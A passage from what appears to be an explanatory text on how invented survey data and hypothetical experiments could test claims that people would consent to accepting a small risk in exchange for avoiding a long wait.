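A majority should also exceed 50% by more than the margin of error. If neither side has such a majority, the survey hasn't settled the claim.

In the first round of the invented data, respondents preferred waiting ten years to accepting a 5% risk by 74% to 11%, which would contradict a defender who said that people would rather take the risk. But 56% accepted a 0.1% risk when the alternative was "never", so the first round would have supported a defender who claimed only that, and her claim would then depend on the second interview.

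Testing the informed-opinion claim requires a further experiment, because the respondents in the table read only a paragraph. Researchers would randomly assign some respondents to a weekend of briefings and discussion and compare them with the rest. If 58% of the briefed group then accepted a 1% risk, compared with 44% of the others, the claim would pass at that risk level, provided that few people had dropped out. If the briefing instead lowered acceptance, that would be equally clear evidence against the claim.

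To test the ideal-agent claim, the researchers could look for conflicting answers. Someone who accepts a 5% risk in the first interview but refuses a 1% risk in the second, with the same benefit and alternative, has either changed his mind or made a mistake. The researchers could show him both answers and ask which he stands by. If most people who resolved such conflicts moved towards accepting the risk, a defender of the claim would have some evidence that clearer thinking leads people towards consent. She still couldn't assume that this trend would continue up to perfect rationality.
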